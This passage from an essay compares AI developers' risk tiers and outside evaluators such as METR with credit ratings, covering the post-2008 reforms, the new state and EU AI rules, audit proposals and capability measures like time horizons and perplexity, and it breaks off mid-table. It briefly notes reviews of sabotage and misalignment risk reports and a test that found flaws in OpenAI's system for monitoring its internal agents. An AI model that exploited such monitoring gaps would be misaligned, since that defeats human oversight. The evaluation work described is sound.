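METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments for more than a year. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and summarized the redactions in the public version.

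A developer can also leave out evidence without visible redactions. Anthropic's February Risk Report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to exclude this material. In its original review of the same section, METR wrote that without other evidence, such as its own tests of the model, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. A reviewer who could only approve or reject the conclusion could not have reported that problem.

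The terms of review changed during the autumn:

| Work | METR's access | Anthropic's control over publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, October 20 | The internal Risk Report only | Could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November 5 | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact anything that was not public | Most of the key evidence redacted |
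| Embedded evaluation, announced October 15 | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto, but can redact within set categories | Continuing |

The first row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced the new terms. The second row shows why the right to disclose redactions matters. METR could publish its main conclusions and reveal that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for them, so readers knew how much they had to rely on METR's judgment.

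Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools for the embedded evaluation. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their findings. But Anthropic decides whether information falls into a category it may redact, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An outside arbitrator would be a better judge of this, since the company has an interest in the decision.

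Bot Mutiny reports that METR accepted no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Access can put the same pressure on an unpaid evaluator as a fee would, because the developer can withdraw that access.

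Other evaluators will have ordinary business ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally, and names the consulting firm Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so finding leading models unsafe could hurt its main business. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding evaluators, and it plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support them.

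OpenAI has also let outsiders examine its safeguards. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the live system, but METR had not verified the fixes when Bot Mutiny summarized the work.

### Objections to the evaluators

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

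The point about authority is correct, because METR can publish an objection but can't change a tier or block a model's release. The point about closeness is harder to assess. METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence, and in November it disagreed with the company about whether the July models might have crossed a threshold. Those two published disagreements don't rule out the possibility that ties to developers could still influence which questions METR asks or how gently it phrases an answer.

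Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because developers' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra says evaluators should first produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the quality of the evaluators' work, and a developer would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

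Griffin and Tang could show that a credit rating agency had inflated its grades because they could compare the grades with the agency's own model. If an AI evaluator published only a tier, nobody could make that comparison. But evaluators can't publish everything when the evidence would help a competitor or someone building a weapon, so the public will have to trust an evaluator for some decisions.

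### After ratings left federal rules

Congress tried to undo regulatory reliance on credit ratings when it passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. Section 939A required federal agencies to find every rule that relied on ratings, remove the reference and substitute another standard of creditworthiness, a process that took years.

For securitizations, banking regulators replaced the grade with a formula. Let K_G be the capital a bank would need for each dollar of the underlying loans, and W the share of those loans that are seriously overdue or already in default. The first step is

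K_A = (1 − W) × K_G + 0.5 × W

Now take a tranche that starts to lose money when losses on the pool reach a share A and is wiped out when they reach D. If A is greater than K_A, the capital for each dollar of the tranche is

K = 0.5 × K_A × (e^(−2(A − K_A)/K_A) − e^(−2(D − K_A)/K_A)) / (D − A)

with a minimum of 1.6 cents. For the senior 80 percent of a pool of ordinary mortgages, K_G is 0.04, A is 0.2 and D is 1:

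| Loans seriously overdue | Capital needed for $100 of the senior tranche |
|---|---|
| 0% | $1.60 |
| 20% | $2.94 |
| 30% | $8.69 |

This formula replaces an agency's possibly biased forecast with facts about the recent past. An issuer can't shop for a better result, and required capital rises as borrowers fall behind. But the formula wouldn't have given much warning in 2006. A pool of new, poorly documented mortgages with no late payments would have needed $1.60 in capital, the same as under the old rule for AAA securities.

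For corporate loans, the standard American rule now generally requires $8 of capital per $100 lent, whether the borrower is very safe or close to failing. That removes the regulatory license, but it also means banks have the same incentive as insurers did to buy the riskiest assets within a class.

### Modeled losses and insurers' capital

Section 939A did not apply to insurance regulators, who work for the states. They had already stopped using ratings for home mortgage securities in 2009, and their association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate losses on each security. The insurer's capital charge then depended on how the expected loss compared with the security's value on the insurer's books.

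Suppose a security with a face value of $100 will repay either $90 or $50, with equal odds, an average of $70. An insurer that has written it down to $70 expects no further loss, so the security goes into the safest class. At the time, a life insurer faced a charge of 0.4 percent for that class, or 28 cents. If the security repays only $50, the insurer loses $20. Under the old system, a CCC rating would have meant a charge of about 23 percent, or $16.

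The reform improved how regulators measured risk but weakened the protection against it. Becker and Opp (2013) found that the new estimates were not inflated and forecast losses efficiently. Yet insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for these securities in 2012, when the old rules would have required $19.36 billion. Hanley and Nikolova (2021) also found that the change greatly reduced capital requirements.

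Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022) found that after the reform, insurers were much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets, especially if they were short of capital. That probably reduced forced sales. But insurers also bought more of the riskier new mortgage securities and crowded out other investors.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it replaced developers' tiers with its own excellent capability tests and attached lighter safeguards to the results at the same time. The insurance reform suggests making the two changes separately. If a regulator first applies the new tests with the old safeguards, outsiders can see the effect of each change.

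### The dispute over private ratings

State insurance regulators kept using ratings for most other bonds. As insurers moved into private loans, many relied on private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to the borrower and its investors. These loans have no public market price to compare with the rating, and often no second agency has rated them.

The NAIC's analysts compared their grades with private ratings for 109 investments and found the private ratings almost three notches higher on average. The sample was small, and the analysts could have been too strict. The NAIC removed the analysis from its website in 2025 after it drew criticism. That November, Colm Kelleher, chairman of the Swiss bank UBS, compared insurers' use of small rating agencies to the rating of subprime securities before 2008. Private lenders disputed the comparison.

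Under a procedure that took effect in January 2026, the NAIC's analysts can challenge a rating if it differs from their own assessment by at least three notches. Insurers can respond with more information before the analysts overrule the rating. The tolerance is wide enough that the average gap in the earlier comparison would go unchallenged. The procedure also requires the regulator to have enough staff to form its own opinion, an expense that relying on ratings was meant to avoid.

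An unpublished AI tier would raise similar problems. If a developer could show a regulator a confidential assessment from an evaluator it chose, neither the public nor other evaluators could check whether the tier was too low.

### When liability makes assessors cautious

Lawmakers can also make assessors pay for their mistakes. Dodd-Frank made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies and for the SEC to penalize them. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings before and after July 2010, using data from 2006 to 2012:

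| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a rating below investment grade, relative to before | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Odds of a false warning, relative to before | 1.00 | 1.84 |
| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | 1.02% | 0.65% |
| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | 2.46% | 1.25% |

A false warning here is a rating below investment grade on a bond that does not default within a year. Most such bonds survive any given year, so this measure overlaps heavily with the first. The price reactions are better evidence that ratings became less informative, because investors paid less attention to downgrades once agencies had a reason to issue them defensively. Dimitrov and colleagues controlled for economic conditions and borrowers' characteristics, but a calmer period after the crisis could still explain part of the change.

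The penalties were one-sided because an agency may be sued if it rates a bond too high and the borrower defaults, but is unlikely to be sued if a borrower it rated low stays solvent. The effects were larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P therefore had more reputation to protect.

Another provision made agencies liable as experts for ratings that issuers quoted in their registration documents. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the provision for those securities.

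If AI evaluators were liable only for placing a model in too low a tier, they would probably place models they were unsure about higher. That would be safer, but it would make the tiers less informative, and some evaluators might refuse to assign tiers at all. Making evaluators liable for concealing evidence or skipping an agreed test would reduce these problems, because they could avoid liability by working carefully instead of choosing a higher tier.

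### What triggers duties under the new AI laws

Four sets of rules now refer to developers' safety frameworks, and none of them works quite like the old bank rules:

| Rules | Who is covered | Effect of the developer's own tier | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Indirect, through the published framework | Developers must describe how they use it |
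| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in revenue | Indirect, through the published framework | No audit requirement |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Indirect, in a similar law | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it and have a model with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Direct, in deciding whether to proceed | Usually required |

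A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the numbers a model learns and tokens are pieces of text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This meets the European presumption but falls well short of the California threshold. Computation triggers are crude, because better methods can produce a dangerous model with less computation. But unlike capability triggers, they are hard for a developer to influence by testing weakly.

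SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which may have several tiers, and how it applies safeguards based on its assessments. The statute doesn't say what the tiers should be or which safeguards each one needs. A developer that releases a model rated High without the protections its framework requires for that tier may have broken the law, but if the framework requires none, the state has no commitment to enforce.

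The developer can also change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance. That prohibition might not cover a true but uninformative statement, such as saying that acceleration is below a factor of 2 when the estimate is 1.97.

New York's law is similar. The legislature's original version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments replaced this ban with rules closer to California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents.

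Illinois goes further on outside review. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits' effect on tiers will depend on what the auditors examine. If auditors only check whether a developer followed its own framework, they could approve a company that followed its procedure exactly and still put a model in the wrong tier.

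The EU code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show compliance with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories should define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. They use these tiers, or other suitable criteria, to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and should not proceed if it isn't. They should normally also use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator can be found. The European Commission's AI Office can question the developer's reasoning.

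The EU can impose much larger fines than California. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.002 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year. The EU can fine the same developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion.

### How close this is to reliance before 2008

Bank rules before 2008 attached lighter legal duties to better private credit ratings. Under the American AI laws, a developer has the same statutory duties whether or not its model reaches High or Critical, so a low tier does not yet work as a regulatory license.

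These laws rely on the developer's own written promise. This creates a different incentive, to write a vague framework, because it is harder to break than a precise one. No study has tested whether developers have weakened their frameworks in response, and the reasons Anthropic gave for rewriting its policy in February 2026 did not depend on SB 53. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive by setting a minimum standard for what a framework must contain.

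The EU code is closer to the old system because a privately assigned tier can help determine whether a developer may proceed. But the AI Office can examine the evidence and reject the developer's conclusion, whereas a bank examiner before 2008 could not normally give a AAA security the capital charge of a BBB one just because the rating looked wrong.

Some plausible additions would bring AI law much nearer to reliance as banks practiced it:

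- exempting models below a certain tier from audits, incident reporting or a waiting period before release;
- treating a low tier, or an evaluator's certificate, as a defense in a lawsuit;
- allowing hospitals, banks or government departments to buy only models in certain tiers;
- accepting assessments only from a short official list of evaluators that newcomers can't join.

Exemptions from a higher tier could be worth a lot to developers. If the higher tier requires a $20 million audit and delays a product that earns $50 million a week by two weeks, a lower tier is worth up to $120 million to the developer. Most of that comes from the delay, so a cheaper audit would leave most of the incentive to seek a lower tier in place. If the law lets the developer apply the higher tier's safeguards provisionally and release the model while the audit continues, the advantage of the lower tier shrinks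 to about $20 million plus the cost of the safeguards.

### Proposals for auditing AI developers

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Governments would set the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and the private regulators would compete to find good ways to achieve them. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later helped found Anthropic.

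They draw three lessons from rating agencies. Governments need the budget and independence to supervise private regulators closely. Governments should also protect competition among those regulators, if necessary by limiting market share. Finally, governments must be able to carry out a threat to remove an approved regulator. That threat was never credible for Moody's or S&P because so many rules and contracts depended on their ratings.

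Supervision of the rating agencies was weak. Congress gave the SEC more power over them in 2006 but prohibited it from regulating the substance of ratings. Dodd-Frank created an office to inspect the agencies, but when Clark and Hadfield wrote, its annual report did not name those that had broken the rules. The office had no enforcement power of its own.

The lesson on competition is the weakest of the three, given Becker and Milbourn's results. Clark and Hadfield partly anticipate this, warning that private regulators without strong oversight may compete by lowering their standards. Limits on market share would do little to prevent that, and stopping companies from choosing their own regulator would help more.

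As a more hopeful example, they cite a program through which five countries accept a single private audit of a medical device manufacturer. Officials sometimes observe the audits. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth shows that manufacturers found the program convenient, but it doesn't show whether the program made devices safer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a more detailed plan. It defines four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. Level 1 corresponds to current best practice, and the paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 2 audits use more private information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine more of the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the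 developer, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

The plan has several protections that rating agencies lacked. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Audit conclusions would expire when their assumptions stopped being true, which addresses the risk that an assessment outlasts the model it describes.

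Cotra's objection applies here, because auditors can do little without a written standard. Some of the plan's many contributors also work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could gain from a large auditing market. The assurance levels are also a coarse scale. If a law gave lighter treatment to any developer with a level 2 audit, auditors would be selling access to that treatment, and the plan acknowledges that it still needs alternatives to payment by the company being audited.

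*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most sensitive model tests. Private firms could audit governance and security under public supervision. The recommendation draws on a study of nine American auditing regimes, in fields such as aviation, telecommunications and medical software. Public bodies were more involved where failures could hurt outsiders, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. All four conditions apply to dangerous AI capabilities.

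The study describes who audits in each industry but does not measure whether public auditors do it better. A government that follows the advice may also need to compete with AI companies to hire hundreds of specialists.

### Using a second opinion

A law doesn't have to choose between the developer and an outsider. Suppose each would miss 20 percent of the models that belong in the higher tier, and would wrongly place there 10 percent of those that don't. If their errors are independent, the result depends on whose opinion prevails when they disagree:

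| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safer models placed too high |
|---|---|---|
| Developer decides alone | 20% | 10% |
| The higher tier prevails | 4% | 19% |
| The lower tier prevails | 36% | 1% |

When two assessors disagree about a model's tier, using the higher one suits AI because missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than flagging a safe one. A developer that shops for the most favorable assessment gets the lower tier instead. A second assessment adds much less if both assessors rely on the same saturated benchmarks, because they will tend to miss the same models. The outside assessor should therefore design some of its own tests.

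The credit evidence supports having a public body appoint that outside evaluator from a pool and pay it from a levy on all large developers, with access guaranteed by law. The developer would propose a tier, and the evaluator would publish its own, along with a list of any evidence it could not disclose. If the two tiers differed, the higher tier's safeguards would apply until the public body had examined the evidence and decided.

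## Publishing continuous estimates alongside tiers

Even when a neutral assessor assigns a tier, it doesn't show how close a model is to the next threshold. Credit grades have the same gap, and many lenders fill it by using a continuous estimate of default risk alongside the grade, which they can update daily. AI developers could likewise publish a continuous estimate alongside each tier. They already have several candidate measures, though most measure capability rather than danger.

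### Distance to default

In 1974 the economist Robert Merton pointed out that the shares of an indebted company work like an option. If the company's assets are worth more than its debt when the debt falls due, the shareholders repay the lenders and keep the rest. If the assets are worth less, the shareholders walk away and the lenders take what is left. A company therefore defaults when its assets end up below its debt, and its distance to default is

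DD = [ln(V/D) + (μ − σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

Here V is the value of the assets today, D is the debt due in T years, μ is the expected growth rate of the assets, and σ is their volatility, the standard deviation of their yearly growth. The numerator is how far above the debt the assets are expected to be when it falls due, on a logarithmic scale. Dividing by σ√T converts this to standard deviations. If growth follows a bell curve, the chance of default is Φ(−DD), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

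Take a company that owes 100 in a year and whose assets should grow by 6 percent:

| Situation | Assets | Volatility | Distance to default | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 160 | 20% | 2.55 | 0.5% |
| After a fall in asset value | 140 | 20% | 1.88 | 3.0% |
| After a rise in volatility instead | 160 | 25% | 2.00 | 2.3% |

In S&P's records, about 0.5 percent of BB companies and 3 percent of B companies default within a year, so losing an eighth of its assets moves this company down a whole letter grade, from BB to B.

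Nobody can observe the value or volatility of a company's assets directly, but investors can see the share price and how much it moves. Merton's model links the two pairs of numbers, so an analyst can solve for the hidden pair. At a safe interest rate of 4 percent, the company's shares would be worth about 64 in total at the start, with a volatility of about 50 percent. After the fall in assets, they would be worth about 44. An analyst who saw that drop could raise the estimate of default risk the same day.

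The bell curve understates the default risk of very safe companies. A distance of 4 implies a default chance of 0.003 percent, but companies at that distance default more often. Commercial versions of the model therefore estimate the chance from the share of past companies at the same distance that went on to default.

Credit spreads also provide a continuous estimate, through the formula applied earlier to Lehman Brothers, but they usually overstate the chance of default because they include a reward for bearing risk. In Merton's model, assuming that assets grow only at the risk-free interest rate removes that reward from the calculation. For the company above, using 4 percent growth instead of 6 reduces the distance to default to 2.45 and raises the chance of default from 0.5 to 0.7 percent. The higher figure is used to price insurance against default, while the lower one is the forecast.

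### Accuracy against stability

An analyst can convert a market price into a letter grade by finding the grade whose typical spread is closest to the borrower's. *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability* (Cantor and Mann, 2006) compared such market-based grades with Moody's ratings. The market-based grades predicted default better over short horizons, but they changed far more often, and many of the changes soon reversed. Cantor and Mann worked for Moody's, which had an interest in defending ratings that change slowly, though simple arithmetic would lead us to expect such a trade-off.

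Suppose a monthly market signal equals a borrower's true position on the scale plus a random error with a standard deviation of one notch. One analyst uses the latest reading, and another averages the last 12:

| | Latest reading | 12-month average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right notch while nothing changes | 38% | 92% |
| Average error six months after a three-notch fall | None | 1.5 notches |

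The first analyst's grade will move in about 73 percent of months even when nothing changes. The second analyst's grade will rarely move without cause, but it will be badly out of date when lenders most need it.

An AI developer can publish a continuous capability estimate alongside a tier and use them for different purposes. If safeguards depend on the tier, the estimate can rise and fall from month to month without the developer having to add and then remove controls.

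### Time horizons and capability indices

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, comes from a fitted curve. If p is the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a human expert t minutes, the curve is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

A more capable model has a higher α, while β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is one half, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). With α at 4 and β at 0.8, that is 32 minutes. The model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes, and 18 percent of the time on two-hour tasks. An attacker who could make 20 independent attempts at a two-hour task would have a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the 32-minute time horizon could understate the danger considerably.

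Equal proportional increases in time horizon do not always reflect equal increases in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes results for 26 models on METR's 228 software tasks. It finds that difficulty for AI barely rises as the time a task takes humans goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian also note that METR lacked usable human timings for 29 percent of the tasks and relied on a value from an expert for those. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

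The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, covers more than software. It treats benchmarks rather as a school examiner treats questions, estimating the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. In simplified form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If D is 140 and a is 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should score 73 percent and one with an ability of 130 should score 27 percent. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, the index draws on tests of coding, mathematics, agentic work, knowledge and writing. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

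Epoch AI already publishes lower and upper bounds with its scores. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3, with bounds of 129.9 and 138.7, and the February 2025 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 135.8, with bounds of 132.7 and 137.6. If a tier began at 135, it would separate the two models, even though Gemini's range lies entirely within Claude's.

Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, includes models the company has not released. Mowshowitz notes that adding the latest of these raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He thinks that someone with only the public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace.

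A general index can be a poor guide to a particular danger. Two Anthropic models, for example, had similar index scores but different research ability. Epoch's index is best suited to measuring how fast models are improving overall, which is close to what Anthropic's research threshold concerns.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a more basic measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and use it to inform shared safety standards. If a model gives probability p₁ to the correct first token, p₂ to the correct second one and so on through N tokens, then

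log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower value means better prediction. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code. The values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts them, assuming natural logarithms, into the typical probability a model gives to the correct token:

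| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| About 0.76 | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative capabilities, which OpenAI expects | 50–51% |

Perplexity is attractive because developers can measure it without writing new tests each year, and it keeps improving after models saturate most benchmarks. Cotra welcomed it as a natural thing to track and limit.

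But Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that perplexity reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but have similar perplexity, because OpenAI made most of its progress in that time through later training and reasoning. A tier system based on perplexity would probably have put these two very different models in the same tier.

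Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900, and another splits it into 800 tokens at 1.10 per token, for a total of 880. The second model predicts the passage better, although its log-perplexity per token is worse. Developers can correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters, but they would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI acknowledges that its own set of unseen text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement method may explain part of the curve's shape.

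Even a perfect comparison would leave the most important link, between values and capabilities, uncertain. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. Developers can say that new mathematics appeared at a value of 0.76 only because they have seen it, and they can't yet say at which value a model would be able to design a weapon.

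Eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI would use perplexity and other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be. Using several measures seems right, since perplexity alone could show that a model should be examined more closely but not what the examination would find.

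### From capability to risk

A capability measure describes what a model can do. Risk also depends on who tries to misuse it, whether its safeguards stop them and how well the targets defend themselves. An invented example about phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages, shows how far the two can diverge:

| | No AI | AI helps attackers | AI helps attackers and defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
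| Messages that get past filters | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Recipients fooled by those messages | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Successes per million messages | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |

The model is equally capable in the last two columns, but the risk in one is two and a half times that in the other.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling such chains with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others, and each quantity has a probability given the ones it depends on. New evidence about one quantity changes the estimates of the others.

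Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model can write messages that fool 5 percent of recipients, and otherwise the rate stays at 2 percent. With the old filters, they should expect 2,600 successes per million messages. The model then passes a test that a capable model would pass 90 percent of the time and an incapable one 30 percent of the time. The chance that it is capable rises to

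(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

and the expected number of successes rises to about 3,300. The network thus converts a test result into an estimate of harm, and anyone can dispute a particular link in it.

Jackson and colleagues say existing cyber thresholds often rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have weak links to evidence. They want quantitative thresholds "so that we know when we are approaching them". The AI company Magic has one of the few numerical thresholds. Its policy applies when a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new software flaws. Meta starts from harmful outcomes, such as an automated break-in at a well-protected company, and works back to the abilities that would make them possible. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their own method with phishing and do not propose a single threshold.

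The method's weakness is that it needs probabilities few people have measured, such as how likely criminals are to switch to a new tool. Phishing is common enough that some data exist, but analysts would have to guess many of the probabilities in a network about biological weapons.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests a way to use such estimates without trusting them too much. A risk threshold states how much risk is acceptable. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The paper recommends that AI companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

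Suppose society accepts a 0.1 percent chance per year that a model enables a certain attack. Twenty groups a year try to use the model, and safeguards stop 95 percent of them, so one group gets its full help. That group's chance of success depends on the model's score on a capability test:

| Capability score | Chance that a group succeeds |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01% |
| 60 | 0.1% |
| 70 | 1% |

The capability threshold should then be 60. But if 200 groups try, or if safeguards stop only half of the original 20, ten groups get through and the threshold should be 50. An estimate this sensitive can show that a threshold of 70 is much too high, but not whether 58 would be better than 60.

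Koessler and colleagues say that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They think stating an acceptable level of risk has several advantages, including making it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting more risk once it has a model to sell. But they warn that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates. They also note that choosing an acceptable level means weighing harms against benefits, and they think regulators have the most legitimacy to make that choice.

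### METR's estimate against a cutoff of 2

A tier leaves out numbers like METR's estimate that AECI scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader judgment was less precise, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

How likely is it that the true value is above an illustrative cutoff of 2? A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, suits a ratio that cannot be negative. Its standard deviation on the logarithmic scale follows from the width of the interval:

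s = (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.159

Centering the curve on 1.9 gives

1 − Φ((ln 2 − ln 1.9) / 0.159) = 37%

But 1.9 is not in the middle of METR's interval, even on a logarithmic scale. The middle is 2.05, and centering the curve there gives 56 percent. The earlier figure of about 40 percent came from a curve with a wider upper half. Other readings of Anthropic's scores give lower chances, if the error stays in proportion to the estimate:

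| Reading | Central value | Chance of being above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of METR's interval | 2.05 | 56% |
| METR's central estimate | 1.9 | 37% |
| Estimate before the latest internal models | 1.7 | 15% |
| A one-time jump followed by a steeper slope | 1.63 | 10% |

The last reading comes from *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (dprkay, 2026). It assumes that Anthropic's Mythos models brought a single large improvement, after which progress continued at 1.63 times its earlier rate. If the error keeps its absolute size instead of shrinking with the estimate, the two lowest chances become about 18 and 13 percent.

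These percentages use a different baseline from Anthropic's threshold, so they don't give the chance that the company has crossed it. METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy, as Cotra summarizes it, refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. AP (2026) used a third baseline when it described the result as development around twice as fast as a year earlier.

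Small differences in the baseline matter when an estimate is this close to a cutoff. If the policy's baseline were 10 percent slower than METR's, the estimate would rise from 1.9 to 2.11 and the chance of being above 2 would rise from 37 to 63 percent. With a baseline 10 percent faster, the estimate would be 1.73 and the chance 18 percent.

The policy also asks whether AI plausibly caused the acceleration, which the ratio can't show. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's similar doubling in late 2025 might reflect the same change in training, made later. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. However, a new training method could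 raise the pace without more computing power. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now. A developer should therefore publish its estimate of the pace separately from its estimate of the cause.

### A disclosure template

A short table beside each tier would give outsiders most of what they need. The example applies METR's figures to the illustrative cutoff of 2, so it is not a statement of Anthropic's actual tier:

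| Item | What to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|
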